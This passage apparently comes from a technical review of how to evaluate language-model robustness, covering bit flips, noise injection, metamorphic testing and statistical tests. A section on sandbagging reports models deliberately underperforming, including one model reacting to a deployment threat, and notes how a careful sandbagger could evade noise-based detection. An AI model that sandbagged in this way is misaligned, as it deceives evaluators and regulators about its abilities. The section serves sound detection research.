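As Chai and colleagues added faults, crashes increased much faster than silent changes, which sometimes levelled off. The researchers suggest that many runs crashed before they could return a wrong answer. A system could therefore have a low rate of silent changes because it often crashes, so it helps to report all the outcome classes together.

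The leading exponent bit, bit 30 in these 32-bit registers, again had the largest effect. Flipping it silently changed the output in 23.4% of runs for the GPT-2 models and 24.2% for the Llama 3.2 models, compared with under 1% for the low-order bits. Crashes were spread more evenly across the bits, since a small error in an address can cause a crash just as a large one can.

The results by layer agree less well with LLMFI. The first layer of Llama-3.2-3B was by far its most vulnerable, and in the GPT-2 models the weak layers were scattered. Chai and colleagues counted any changed token, while Huang and colleagues measured accuracy with faults at the first token only, so both results may be right. But it is too early to treat the last blocks as the weakest in every model. Chai and colleagues compared tasks using a single question or passage from each dataset because their method is very slow,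 and other prompts could give different rates.

### Why the average misleads

Suppose a model scores 80% without faults. If every fault lowers its score by 2 points, its average score with a fault is 78%. The average is also 78% if 24 faults out of 25 have no effect and the other lowers the score by 50 points, but in that case the model will occasionally drop to 30% without warning.

Random flips behave more like the second case. Liu and Chen flipped each bit of the 8-bit weights in OPT-125M, a small, old model, with a probability of 0.03%, and measured perplexity across 500 random seeds. Most trials stayed close to normal. In 26 of them (5.2%), perplexity rose above 100, the level they treat as catastrophic, and the worst reached 6,442. In representative catastrophic trials, they reproduced the collapse with one of the flips alone.

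They then ran 1,000 trials on each of four larger models:

| Unprotected model | Average flips per trial | Trials above 100 | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.86 million | 2 | 226 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2.3 million | 1 | 153 |
| Llama-2-7B | 15.5 million | 1 | 934 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15.7 million | 34 | 32,500 |

The last two models received almost the same number of flips, yet one failed 34 times as often. This many accidental flips would be extremely unusual, so these are stress tests rather than estimates of how often a model fails in use.

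The mean would misrepresent these results because a single bad trial can shift it noticeably. If the other 999 trials of Llama-2-7B had a perplexity of 6, the mean would be 6.9, as if every trial had degraded slightly. For Qwen2.5-7B, the worst trial alone adds more than 32 to the mean. The median would not reflect any of the failures.

A campaign should report at least the share of trials past a threshold fixed in advance, with an interval. For Qwen2.5-7B, 34 failures in 1,000 trials give a 95% interval of 2.4% to 4.7%. For Llama-2-7B, one failure gives an interval from almost zero to 0.56%, so it can't be distinguished from the two smaller models on this data. The worst result and the number of trials are also worth reporting, because running more trials can only make the worst result worse. Percentiles help if they reach far enough into the tail. For Qwen2.5-7B, the 95th percentile would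 miss all 34 failures, while the 99th would fall among them.

Without an answer key or a reference text, an evaluator can score each trial by its flip rate, the share of final answers on a fixed set of prompts that differ from the fault-free run. All the prompts in a trial must run with the same fault. If each prompt gets its own random fault, the evaluator can't tell one fault that ruins every answer from many faults that each ruin one. This matters most for memory faults, because a damaged weight affects every user until someone reloads the model.

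### Output string dominance

A badly damaged model may respond to every prompt in the same way. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) measure this with output string dominance:

dominance = (number of inputs that receive the commonest output) / (number of inputs)

If 700 of 1,140 different questions get the answer "A", dominance is 0.61. The formula is the same as for the top share of repeated answers, which measures how consistently a model answers one question, but high dominance means that the model gives many different questions the same answer.

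Wang and colleagues looked at the first answer token on 1,140 four-option questions. They deliberately chose which single bits to flip, so their counts don't show how often accidental flips cause a collapse. The counts do show that dominance and accuracy detect different damage. In one set of 64 flips on Llama-2-7B, at least 14 made the model give the same output on more than half the questions, while accuracy fell by less than a tenth of its original value. The most common output was usually "A". The model may have answered "A" when it was unsure and still answered the questions it knew correctly.

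Dominance, like any other measure, has to be compared with a fault-free baseline. Balanced answers to a four-option test give a dominance of 0.25, and the two small models that answered "True" to every yes-or-no question had a dominance of 1 without any fault. The prompts should also call for different answers, because a model that refuses 100 harmful requests in the same words is working as intended.

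A low dominance value doesn't show that a model is undamaged either. In a similar set of 64 flips on Mistral-7B, at least 31 cut accuracy by half or more without any single output reaching a majority. Wang and colleagues also counted first tokens that weren't one of the four options, which again requires no answer key. For 60 of another 64 flips on Llama-2-7B, at least 90% of responses began with such a token, and sometimes these tokens varied so much that dominance alone would have missed the damage.

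## Random noise inside the model as a test of its answers

Studies of compression and bit flips measure how much a disturbance damages a model. Evaluators can also add noise on purpose and use its effects as evidence about the model. An answer that changes under slight noise may be unreliable, and a test score that rises under noise may mean the model had been performing below its ability.

### How a noise test works

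1. Choose where the noise enters. It can go into all the weights, the weights of one layer, or the activations, which are the intermediate results that layers pass on.
2. Choose a range of noise sizes. For Gaussian noise, the size is the standard deviation, σ. Include σ = 0 as a control.
3. At each σ, draw the noise several times with different seeds. Keep each draw fixed while the model writes an answer, so that the whole answer comes from one altered model.
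4. Run the same prompts on every altered model and record the response, such as the entropy of the answers or the accuracy.
5. Plot the response against σ, with a separate line for each seed.

Gaussian noise suits this procedure because its standard deviation, σ, can be increased in small steps. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* (2026), which compares disturbed models with people who have lost language through brain damage, uses it partly for that reason. Setting activations to zero tends to make a model fail abruptly, so its decline can't be plotted as a curve.

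The number of seeds needed depends on what the evaluator measures. In a 2026 preprint, Badkur and Dak added noise to the weights of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Across seeds, the standard deviation was 67.6% of the mean for refusal behaviour but under 13% for capabilities such as maths. With five seeds, the standard error would be about 30% of the mean for refusals and under 6% for capabilities.

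### Why equal σ is not equal disturbance

One output of a layer is a weighted sum of its inputs, y = Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ. Independent noise with standard deviation σ on each weight changes y by an amount with standard deviation σ‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the square root of Σⱼ xⱼ². If the weights themselves look like random draws with standard deviation s, then y has a typical size of s‖x‖. Therefore

relative disturbance ≈ σ / s

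With σ = 0.005, the noise is half as large as a typical weight in a layer where s = 0.01, but only a tenth as large where s = 0.05. A sweep that uses the same σ everywhere may therefore break the layers with small weights while barely affecting the others. Those layers would then seem to matter most, mainly because their weights are small.

The usual remedy is to scale the noise to whatever it disturbs. *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients and Where They Don't* uses multiplicative noise, which changes each weight in proportion to its own size. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) adds noise to the numbers that represent each input token and sets σ as a fraction of their typical size. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (2026) also disturbs representations of the prompt, and fixes the size of the noise exactly:

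ũ = u + α ‖u‖ η / ‖η‖

Here u is the original set of numbers and η is a Gaussian draw. Dividing η by its length and multiplying by α‖u‖ makes the noise exactly α times as large as u for every seed.

Values of σ from different papers are hard to compare. Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, added noise with the same σ to every weight and found that models became incoherent above 0.01. Badkur and Dak used values up to 2.0. They set their "per-tensor" noise separately for each block of weights, so their σ is almost certainly a multiple of the typical weight in the block.

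### Detecting unreliable answers

Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection*, combined noise with ordinary token sampling. The study, from the chip company Qualcomm, covers five models that are now old. For each answer, the method draws random numbers between 0 and a maximum α and adds them to the activations in roughly the top third of the layers. It keeps the same numbers for every token of that answer and samples tokens at a temperature of 0.5. The score is the entropy of the final answers across ten runs, each with fresh noise, and high entropy suggests that the model is making something up.

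The argument for adding noise is that there are two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from questions with several good answers, such as "What is a date?", and no amount of training would remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the limits of the training data. If a fact appeared only once, a model trained on a slightly different collection of text might give a different answer. Liu and colleagues combine the two in one formula:

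p(answer | prompt) = ∫ p(answer | prompt, ω) q(ω) dω

Here ω is a set of weights and q is a distribution over plausible sets of weights. Sampling tokens from one model produces answers for a single ω, while adding noise also varies ω.

Ideally, q would describe the models that the training data supports, but nobody can compute that for a large language model. Liu and colleagues instead use a small region next to the trained weights. They don't show that retraining would produce models like the ones in this region. The noise is also never negative, so it shifts the activations upwards by α/2 on average.

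The paper's direct evidence for two kinds of uncertainty is weak. For each problem in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it computes entropy once from answers generated with noise and greedy decoding, and once from answers sampled without noise. The two entropies had a correlation of 0.58, which the paper interprets as a sign that the two are complementary. But each entropy came from only ten answers, so even entropies from two batches of ordinary samples would not correlate perfectly. The right baseline for the 0.58 would have been the correlation between two such batches.

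Their temperature experiment is more convincing. On GSM8K with Llama-2-7B, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 1.0 without noise left the AUROC at 0.72. Adding noise at a temperature of 0.8 raised it to as much as 0.79, so the noise did more than add sampling randomness.

These are the AUROCs with sampling alone and with added noise:

| Model | GSM8K | CSQA (common sense) | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
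| Gemma-2B | 0.514 → 0.571 | 0.590 → 0.617 | 0.687 → 0.694 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.659 → 0.725 | 0.751 → 0.766 | 0.820 → 0.820 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.781 → 0.813 | 0.730 → 0.750 | 0.776 → 0.794 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.716 → 0.761 | 0.706 → 0.716 | 0.740 → 0.751 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.772 → 0.793 | 0.676 → 0.691 | 0.734 → 0.751 |

The average gain from noise was 0.044 on GSM8K, 0.018 on CSQA and 0.011 on TriviaQA. Liu and colleagues suggest that noise helps more on GSM8K and CSQA because the model writes out its reasoning, which lets small changes build up. On TriviaQA, the choice of score mattered more than the noise. An entropy computed from Llama-2-7B's token probabilities reached 0.793 without noise, compared with 0.751 for answer entropy with noise.

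The grading may also make the method look better than it is. In the GSM8K case study, a question counts as a hallucination if most of its ten answers are wrong. If no answer appears more than four times, at least six must be wrong, so a question with very scattered answers, and therefore high entropy, is automatically labeled a hallucination. Noise that scatters the answers further could strengthen this link between entropy and the label. Grading one separate answer per question, as Farquhar and colleagues did for semantic entropy, avoids the problem.

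Computing the score doesn't require an answer key, but Liu and colleagues needed one to measure AUROC and choose α. They picked α for each model and task from six values, and their choices ranged from 0.03 to 0.11. An evaluator without labels would have to borrow a value chosen elsewhere. A poor choice may still help, because on GSM8K with Llama-2-7B, every noise size from 0.01 to 0.09 did better than no noise at each of the four temperatures tested. Deciding how much entropy should trigger a warning also requires graded examples, unless the evaluator flags as many answers as people have time to check.

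The best α also depended on the layer. It was 0.05 in the upper layers and 0.01 in the middle and lower ones, a difference Liu and colleagues attribute to errors spreading through the layers above. With those values, all three positions gave similar AUROCs, from 0.691 to 0.700, compared with 0.676 without noise. They label this experiment Llama-2-7B on CSQA, but the baseline and the upper-layer result are identical to those in the main results for Llama-2-13B, so one of the labels is probably wrong.

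### Detecting deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a test. A developer might train a model to hide a dangerous skill from regulators, or a model might answer badly because its prompt indicates that a high score will have unwelcome consequences. Tice and colleagues expected noise to disrupt sandbagging before it destroyed the underlying skill, so the score would rise before it fell. They assumed noise would almost never substantially improve a model that wasn't sandbagging.

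Their measure is

improvement ratio = (best accuracy of any noised copy) / (accuracy without noise)

They swept σ from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, drew new noise at every step, and repeated the sweep five times. The final figure is the best of the five sweeps, so it is the maximum over about 500 noised copies. These are some of the 2024 results, on models that are now old:

| Model and test | How it sandbagged | Ratio when honest | Ratio when sandbagging |
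|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium, school science | Prompt | 1.028 | 10.286 |
| Mistral-7B, hazardous knowledge | Prompt | 1.045 | 2.481 |
| Llama-3-8B, GSM8K | Prompt | 1.143 | 1.797 |
| Llama-3-8B, hazardous knowledge | Prompt | 1.074 | 1.178 |
| DeepSeek-7B, GSM8K | Training | 1.000 | 5.000 |
| Mistral Large, GSM8K | Developer's note | 1.075 | 1.515 |

The DeepSeek model was password-locked, meaning it had been trained to answer badly unless the prompt contained a password. Mistral Large was instructed to do its best, but it was also given a note saying that it would not be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. Its accuracy on 30 problems was 66.6%, while two noised copies reached 100%. Their written reasoning no longer mentioned the note. The Mistral case is the most realistic in the study, but it is a single measurement, and deleting one phrase about monitoring from the prompt also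 restored full performance.

In every pairing of model and test, the ratio was higher when the model was sandbagging. But the highest honest ratio, 1.143, was close to the lowest sandbagging ratio, 1.178. The very high ratios also exaggerate how much skill the noise recovered. A ratio of 10.286 is possible only if the score without noise was below 10%, which is suspicious even without a noise test because random guessing on four-option questions gives 25%. Noise that only made the model guess would have produced a ratio of at least 2.6.

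### The best of 500 noised copies

Some noised copies will beat the original by luck, and taking the maximum selects the luckiest. Suppose an honest model scores 70 out of 100, and mild noise changes whether four of its answers are correct, with each change equally likely to help or hurt. The average score stays at 70, but the scores of individual copies have a standard deviation of about √4 = 2 points. Using a normal approximation, the expected best score is:

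| Noised copies | Expected best score | Improvement ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 72.3 | 1.03 |
| 100 | 75.0 | 1.07 |
| 500 | 76.1 | 1.09 |

This overstates the bias in a full sweep, because the strongest noise lowers accuracy and makes many copies unlikely to score highest. Still, luck alone could produce most of the honest ratios that Tice and colleagues measured. They also found that the best score kept rising as they tried up to 100 seeds, and suggested using this to recover hidden performance. But the best score can't fall as more seeds are tried, so its rise is weak evidence of recovered skill.

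The standard solution is to choose the best copies on one set of questions and score them on another. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) did this for 18 models, using 300 copies of each with random changes to the weights. On GSM8K, an average of only 4 of the 20 best copies still beat the original model on new questions.

Some improvements hold up under this check, which is a bigger problem for the sandbagging test. According to *Neural Thickets* (Gan and Isola, 2026), a substantial share of random changes around a large model's weights make it better at some task. Selecting the best copies and combining their answers by vote was competitive with standard methods of further training. *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations* (2026) obtained gains from the same procedure by adding a fixed random bias to the logits instead of changing the weights, so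 it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from better weights and how much from selection and voting. Either way, noise can improve a model that is not sandbagging, contrary to what Tice and colleagues assumed.

### The auditing games

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), published that December by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, FAR.AI and Anthropic, describes a harder test of sandbagging detection. A red team trained five models, some of them password-locked, and a blue team had to identify which were sandbagging. The blue team, which didn't try weight noise, classified one of the five correctly in the first phase and two in the second.

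Taylor and colleagues tried the noise test after the game, when they already knew which models were sandbagging. The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models were underperforming and 1.038 where they were not. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.018), but the spreads, 0.116 and 0.076, were both larger than the gap between the averages. Noise also often improved the sandbagging models after the password had unlocked their full performance. Taylor and colleagues judged the test unreliable because it could not distinguish sandbagging from honest performance with room for improvement. Training on a single correct demonstration always restored the sandbagging models' full performance, although it sometimes improved honest models too.

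In their experience, models that sandbag because of a prompt typically reach a ratio of about 2. Part of the difference may be arithmetic, since the ratio has little room to rise when a model hides only a little of its ability. If noise restores the full performance of a model that can score 80% but scores 70%, the ratio is 1.14, the same as the highest ratio for an honest model in the 2024 study. A careful sandbagger could therefore stay within the range of honest models.

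Unlike the entropy score, the improvement ratio always requires an answer key, because both of its terms are accuracies. Without a key, an evaluator could count how many answers change under noise, but answers change in both honest and sandbagging models. The test therefore can't be used on open-ended research tasks that nobody knows how to grade.

### When the software cannot find an answer

The shape of a noise curve also depends on how the software obtains the model's answer. Likelihood scoring compares the probabilities of the listed options, so it always gives an answer, while generation requires the software to extract one from the model's text.

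Badkur and Dak compared likelihood scoring with generation on MMLU after adding noise (σ = 2.0) to the attention weights of layer 29. Likelihood scoring retained 47.4% of its original performance, while generation fell to 4.4%, and the software failed to extract an answer from 93.1% of responses. A control showed that the scoring method affected the results more than the location of the noise did, although they had first thought that noise in different parts of the model was damaging different abilities. They conclude that likelihood scores don't guarantee that a model with altered weights can still write usable answers.

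The 47.4% is less impressive than it looks, because random guessing among four options would retain 37% of the undisturbed model's score if that score were 68%, for example. The 4.4% may exaggerate the damage. If it is the share of all questions answered correctly, about 64% of the extractable answers were right (4.4 out of 6.9), although those answers may have come mainly from the easier questions.

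The same gap appears in pruned models. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) used questions that each original model had answered correctly under both scoring methods. After pruning, the models could correctly answer 12% of the English questions and 39% of the Swahili ones only when choosing from a list.

Unreadable outputs need a separate category in any noise test. If ten responses to a question are all gibberish, recording each as "invalid" gives an entropy of zero, so the model appears perfectly stable, while treating each as a different answer gives the maximum entropy. In a sandbagging test, noise that happens to fix an honest model's formatting would raise its score without revealing any hidden skill.

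One rule for recognising unreadable output, from *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models*, counts a response as broken if it has at most one character, if more than half of its five-word sequences are repeats, or if fewer than 30% of its characters are letters or digits. A fluent response that never gives an answer would still pass, so the evaluator also has to count responses from which no answer can be extracted.

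## Metamorphic relations applied to language models

Metamorphic testing changes the input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then checks for that effect. It differs from tests that use weight noise, bit flips or new seeds, which leave the prompt unchanged.

### From one input to the next

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998), in *Metamorphic Testing*, proposed the method for ordinary software. The result of a test that finds no error can be used to build new tests, though testers tend to set it aside. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points, x and y, in a network. In a large network, nobody can easily check that a route of length 34 is the shortest. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest route from y to x must have the same length. And if the route passes through a point v, the shortest distances from x to v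 and from v to y must add up to 34. If the program gives 20 and 16, at least one of its three answers is wrong.

Testers call the original input (x to y) the source input. A transformation, such as swapping the two ends, turns it into a follow-up input. The metamorphic relation states how the outputs should then be related, and a violation occurs when they are not related in that way. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write a relation as an implication:

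Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂))

Here f is the program, x₁ is the source input and x₂ is the follow-up. If the inputs are related by Rᵢ, the outputs should be related by Rₒ. Some relations involve more than two inputs, such as the one in which distances add up.

Every correct program satisfies the relation, but so can a program that gives wrong answers. For example, a program that returned 34 for every route would satisfy the relation that swaps the ends, though not the one that uses the sum.

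Most metamorphic relations for language models require the answer to stay the same when the input changes. For example, paraphrasing the input shouldn't change a model's answer about whether one sentence follows from another. Cho and colleagues found a case where GPT-4 answered "neutral" to the original wording and "entailment" to the paraphrase. Other relations require the answer to change in a specific way. If a model reads a text and says that Ann is Ben's parent, it should say that Ben is Ann's child when the question names them in the opposite order.

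### 191 relations and about 560,000 tests

To collect relations, Cho and colleagues searched Google Scholar for work up to June 2024 that mentioned both metamorphic testing and language processing. They found 1,024 papers, discarded those that were off-topic or didn't state their relations, and followed up references. The final 44 papers, all from 2018 or later, contained 191 distinct relations for 24 language tasks.

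They implemented 36 of the relations, favouring those that were common, easy to understand or useful for several tasks. Simple code performed 15 of the transformations, such as adding spaces or typing errors, and a language model, Hermes 2, performed the other 21, such as paraphrasing. The tests covered four tasks: answering questions about a passage, judging whether one sentence follows from another, scoring sentiment, and naming the relation between two people or things in a text. For each task, they drew 1,000 inputs from a public dataset.

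They ran 561,267 groups of source and follow-up inputs on GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 2, all now old. (The breakdowns in the paper add up to 549,548.) Their main measure is

violation rate = (number of groups that violate the relation) / (number of groups)

The average was 18%. It was 14% for GPT-4, 18% for Llama and 21% for Hermes 2, and it ranged from 12% on questions about a passage to 32% on naming relations. The differences between relations were much larger:

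| Change to the input | Expected result | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | Same answer | 10% |
| Capitalisation changed | Same answer | 10% |
| Random sentence added at the end | Same answer | 11% |
| Extra spaces | Same answer | 12% |
| Paraphrase | Same answer | 17% |
| Synonyms | Same answer | 19% |
| Keywords removed | Different answer | 39% |
| Two names swapped, symmetrical relation | Same relation | 6% |
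| Two names swapped, asymmetrical relation | Opposite relation | 80% |

The last two rows use the same transformation. A model that ignored the order of the names would satisfy the relation for "sibling" and violate it for "parent", which may partly explain the gap. A very low violation rate can also mean that a relation is too easy to satisfy. One relation requires that if A implies B and B implies C, then A must not contradict C. Its violation rate was 0%, but it rules out only one of the three possible answers.

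The datasets had answer keys, so Cho and colleagues could also count the wrong answers that the relations missed. In about 27% of groups, the source answer was wrong but the relation held. In another 10%, the source answer was wrong and the relation was violated, so the relations flagged only about 10 of every 37 wrong source answers. They also flagged 11% of groups where the source answer was right, and in many of those the follow-up answer was probably wrong. These counts are least reliable for the task of naming relations, where the software often marked valid answers as wrong.

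*LLMORPH* (Cho, Ruberto and Terragni, 2025) describes a tool built for these tests. In the paper's example, GPT-4o read that a cirque is the area in which a glacier forms and was asked which features glaciers form. It answered "unknown", which is right because the passage doesn't say. After the tool added some spaces to the input, it answered "cirque". The tool reported a violation but not which answer was wrong, so a person still had to work that out.

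### False alarms

A violation doesn't always mean the model made a mistake. Cho and colleagues randomly sampled three violations from each combination of model, task and relation and read 967 of them (the paper's introduction says 937). They judged 62% to be real faults. The share of false alarms ranged from 0% to 70%, depending on the relation and the task.

Multiplying the 62% by the violation rate doesn't give a reliable estimate of how often models really fail. The sample took three violations from each combination, so a combination with thousands of violations counted the same as one with only a few.

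The most common cause of false alarms was a transformation that changed the input too much or too little. For example, one that was meant to misspell a word changed "capital" to "apitpul" in "What is the capital of Chile?", and a model that can't answer the resulting question hasn't necessarily failed. The same change may also be harmless for one task but not for another. Replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review shouldn't change a label of "positive", but it could reasonably raise a numerical sentiment score.

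Hyun, Ali and Babar (2025), in *Search-based Selection of Metamorphic Relations for Optimized Robustness Testing*, try to correct for this by multiplying the violation rate by the similarity between the original and the changed text. In their illustration, mild typing errors have a violation rate of 0.33 and a similarity of 0.87, for a score of 0.29. Errors that make the text almost unreadable have a violation rate of 0.68 but a similarity of only 0.11, so they score 0.07. The score is useful for ranking relations, but it is no longer the share of tests that violate the relation. It also depends on an encoder that detects changes in meaning, and Hoche and colleagues found that general-purpose encoders can fail to detect even contradictions.

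LLMORPH compares free-text answers with a small sentence encoder. By default, it treats two answers as equivalent at a similarity of 0.8 and as different at 0.4. Cho and colleagues chose these thresholds to reduce false alarms while keeping 75% of the real faults in a preliminary sample. The encoder still did not match "unknown" with differently worded admissions of ignorance, which caused 31% of the false alarms on questions about a passage. A model could also correctly answer "son" once and "successor" the next time when asked how Charles II was related to Charles I. Tasks with a fixed list of answers did not have this problem.

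**Sampling variation.** The two answers may differ because the model doesn't always give the same answer to the same input. To check this, Cho and colleagues took all 99,099 groups that had violated a relation and ran each one nine more times. Only 28% violated it in all ten runs, but 62% did in at least six. They conclude that this kind of variation is not a major concern.

Their results suggest that it is. One of the 36 relations leaves the input unchanged, so a violation can only come from the model's own variation or a faulty comparison. Its violation rate was 10%. They tested word insertion on the same tasks and almost the same number of groups, and its rate was 17%, so more than half of those violations might have occurred without the insertion. The rates for capital letters, extra spaces and an added sentence were barely above 10%. The tests of these three changes covered the four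 tasks in different proportions, so the comparison is rough, but their rates are weak evidence that models are sensitive to such changes. The reruns couldn't show this because they left out every group that had passed the first time.

Any relation that expects the same answer therefore needs the same control as weight noise does, a second run of the unchanged input.

### The same pairs on a perturbed model

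Terragni suggests rerunning a set of relations whenever the model changes and watching the violation rate. The same approach works for a copy with rounded weights, added noise or a flipped bit:

1. Generate the follow-up inputs once and save them.
2. Run the original model on every pair of source and follow-up inputs, and record whether the relation holds. Do this twice to measure the baseline variation.
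3. Run the perturbed copy on the same pairs.
4. For each pair, compare the two results.

Unless the user specifies another model, LLMORPH uses the model under test to write the paraphrases and other complex transformations. A damaged copy would then write its own follow-up inputs, and the evaluator couldn't tell whether a change in the results came from worse answers or different inputs.

Suppose that the original violates a relation on 180 of 1,000 pairs and the copy violates it on 200. These totals could come from the following counts:

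| | Copy: relation holds | Copy: violation |
|---|---|---|
| Original: relation holds | 770 | 50 |
| Original: violation | 30 | 150 |

The violation rate rose by (50 − 30)/1,000, or 2 percentage points, although the result changed for 80 pairs. Comparing pair by pair also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error of the 2-point rise is 0.9 points, whereas it would be 1.8 if the two models had run on separate sets of 1,000 pairs. (If one question supplies several pairs, the evaluator has to compute the error over questions, as with repeated samples.)

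False alarms matter less in this comparison because many of them affect both models equally. A question about the "apitpul" of Chile, for example, is an equally invalid test of the original and the copy. False alarms from faulty comparisons of answers cancel less reliably, because they depend on how each model words its answers. In the reruns by Cho and colleagues, 46% of the false alarms caused by a bad transformation recurred in all ten runs, but none of those caused by failing to recognise a version of "unknown" did.

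A violation rate can stay at zero even when the perturbation changes every answer. Take a multiple-choice question and its paraphrase, which should get the same answer:

| Model | Source answer | Follow-up answer | Relation | Answers changed from the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | A | A | Holds | – |
| First copy | B | B | Holds | 2 of 2 |
| Second copy | A | B | Violated | 1 of 2 |

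The first copy changed twice as many answers as the second, but only the second violates the relation. If A was correct, the first copy is also less accurate. An evaluator who has the original should therefore report both the flip rate and the violation rate.

With two options and an original pair that agrees, a violation occurs only if exactly one of the two answers flips. If each flips with probability f, independently of the other, this has a probability of

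2f(1 − f)

For f = 0.1, the violation rate is 0.18 if the two answers flip independently and zero if they always flip together. Real flips probably fall in between, because a model that is nearly undecided on a question is usually nearly undecided on its paraphrase too, and the same altered weights process both. The violation rate will then understate how many answers the perturbation changed.

### Reordered answer options

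Relations that require the answer to change in a specific way can catch some of the damage that paraphrase tests miss. For example, if an evaluator reorders the options of a multiple-choice question so that the model's chosen option gets a new letter, the model should answer with that letter. A model that has started to answer "A" to every question would fail this test, even though its answers stay the same under paraphrase.

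In *Bits or permutations*, Khan, L and Misri (2026) applied this relation to two very small Alibaba models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. They used 300 questions from each of four public tests and showed each question with its options in eight orders: the original, its three rotations, and the reverse of each of those four. Each option therefore appeared equally often in each position. They rounded the weights to 8, 6, 4 or 3 bits with the simplest method. As a control, they replaced the rounding error with Gaussian noise of the same average size in each group of 64 weights.

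They measured how often the model's choice differed between one of the first four orders and one of the reversed orders. They call this a flip rate, but it is a violation rate as defined here because it compares two inputs on one model. They also measured slot skew, the model's preference for a position, as the TV between its choices and an even split among the four positions. Neither measure requires an answer key.

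| Model | Weights | Accuracy | Violation rate | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Original | 49.4% | 41.6% | 0.15 |
| 0.6B | 6 bits | 51.2% | 40.0% | 0.10 |
| 0.6B | 4 bits | 35.1% | 64.1% | 0.53 |
| 0.6B | Noise matched to 4 bits, first draw | 38.6% | 57.7% | 0.15 |
| 0.6B | Noise matched to 4 bits, second draw | 33.4% | 65.8% | 0.37 |
| 1.7B | Original | 67.4% | 27.7% | 0.07 |
| 1.7B | 4 bits | 61.8% | 34.1% | 0.12 |
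| 1.7B | Noise matched to 4 bits | 50.0% | 47.9% | 0.19 |

Two random guesses among four options differ 75% of the time, and at 3 bits both models were at or near that rate. Even without perturbation, the smaller model changed its choice in at least one of the eight orders on 77% of the questions.

At 4 bits, the 1.7B model leaned towards position B, with 37% of its answers there. The 0.6B model had a much stronger preference. The original put 40% of its answers in position D, while the 4-bit copy put 78% in position A. One question asks what would be most useful at home in a power failure. The original chose flashlights and batteries in all four rotations. The 4-bit copy answered "A" each time, whatever option was there, and so was right once. Comparing its letters would give perfect agreement, whereas comparing the options behind them shows that it never chose the same one twice. (Khan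 and colleagues selected this question by a rule that favours such cases, so it isn't typical.)

A less accurate model is usually less consistent too, so some of the extra violations are expected. To estimate how many, Khan and colleagues randomly replaced answers from the original model until its accuracy matched that of the copy. For the 0.6B model at 4 bits, this predicts a violation rate of 69.2%, compared with the 64.1% they measured. For the 1.7B model, it predicts 39.3%, compared with 34.1%. Loss of accuracy is therefore enough to account for the extra violations. The test is lenient, though, because a real model often repeats the same wrong answer in several orders, which keeps violations down. The skew is harder to explain by loss of accuracy, since the same calculation predicts 0.06 for both models, well below the measured 0.53 and 0.12.

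It isn't clear whether rounding itself causes the position preference. The two noise draws for the 0.6B model had the same size and differed only in their seed, but one left the skew at 0.15 and the other raised it to 0.37. Two draws that far apart can't show whether the 0.53 from rounding is unusual. An evaluator who had run only one of them would have concluded either that noise creates a position preference or that it doesn't, depending on the seed.

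In the 1.7B model, noise did far more damage than rounding of the same size. The noise was drawn only once for the full set of questions, but a second draw on the easiest test gave nearly the same accuracy as the first (68.1% and 68.3%, compared with 79.9% for rounding). Felicio found that noise and compression flip about the same number of tokens, but in copies whose output probabilities had moved equally far. Khan and colleagues instead made the changes to the weights equal in size. Such changes can evidently move the outputs by different amounts, so the two findings need not conflict.

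The perturbation also changed which questions were sensitive to order. In the original 0.6B model, reordering never changed the answers to the questions with the widest margins. In the 4-bit copy, it changed the answers to those same questions in 51% of comparisons. Khan and colleagues ranked the questions by how often their answers changed and compared the rankings of different copies. The correlation was 0.95 between the original and the 8-bit copy, 0.20 between the original and the 4-bit copy, and 0.15 for the two noise draws. For the 1.7B model, the correlation between the original and the 4-bit copy was 0.64. A list of fragile questions made with the original model is therefore a poor guide to a heavily perturbed copy, at least for a model this small.

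Averaging the probabilities over the four rotations removes much of the position preference, because each option appears once in the favoured position. For the 4-bit copy of the 0.6B model, averaging raised accuracy from 35.1% to 47.8% and cut the violation rate from 64.1% to 31.0%. It cut the original model's violation rate to 19.3%, so the copy remained less consistent than the original.

All of these results come from the probabilities of the four letters after the prompt, which always yield an answer. With the second noise draw, the letters had 44% of the total probability, compared with 79% in the original model. In ordinary use, that copy would often have started its response with something other than one of the four letters, which the violation rate doesn't count as a failure.

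## Statistical tests for a changed output distribution

Sampled answers vary even when the model is unchanged, so comparing one answer from the original model with one from a noised copy reveals very little about the effect of the noise. An evaluator needs many answers from each and a way to judge whether the two sets differ by more than chance.

### False alarms and power

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, in this case that both models have the same output distribution. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the measured one if the null hypothesis is true. Evaluators usually reject the null hypothesis when p is below 0.05, so a valid test gives a false positive at most 5% of the time when the distributions are the same.

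The power of a test is its chance of detecting a real change. It depends on the number of samples and on the effect size, meaning how far apart the two distributions are. Suppose a model approves an insurance claim in 90% of its samples, and a perturbed copy approves it less often. By the usual normal approximation, 80% power takes this many answers:

| Copy approves | Answers needed from each model |
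|---|---|
| 50% | 17 |
| 80% | about 200 |
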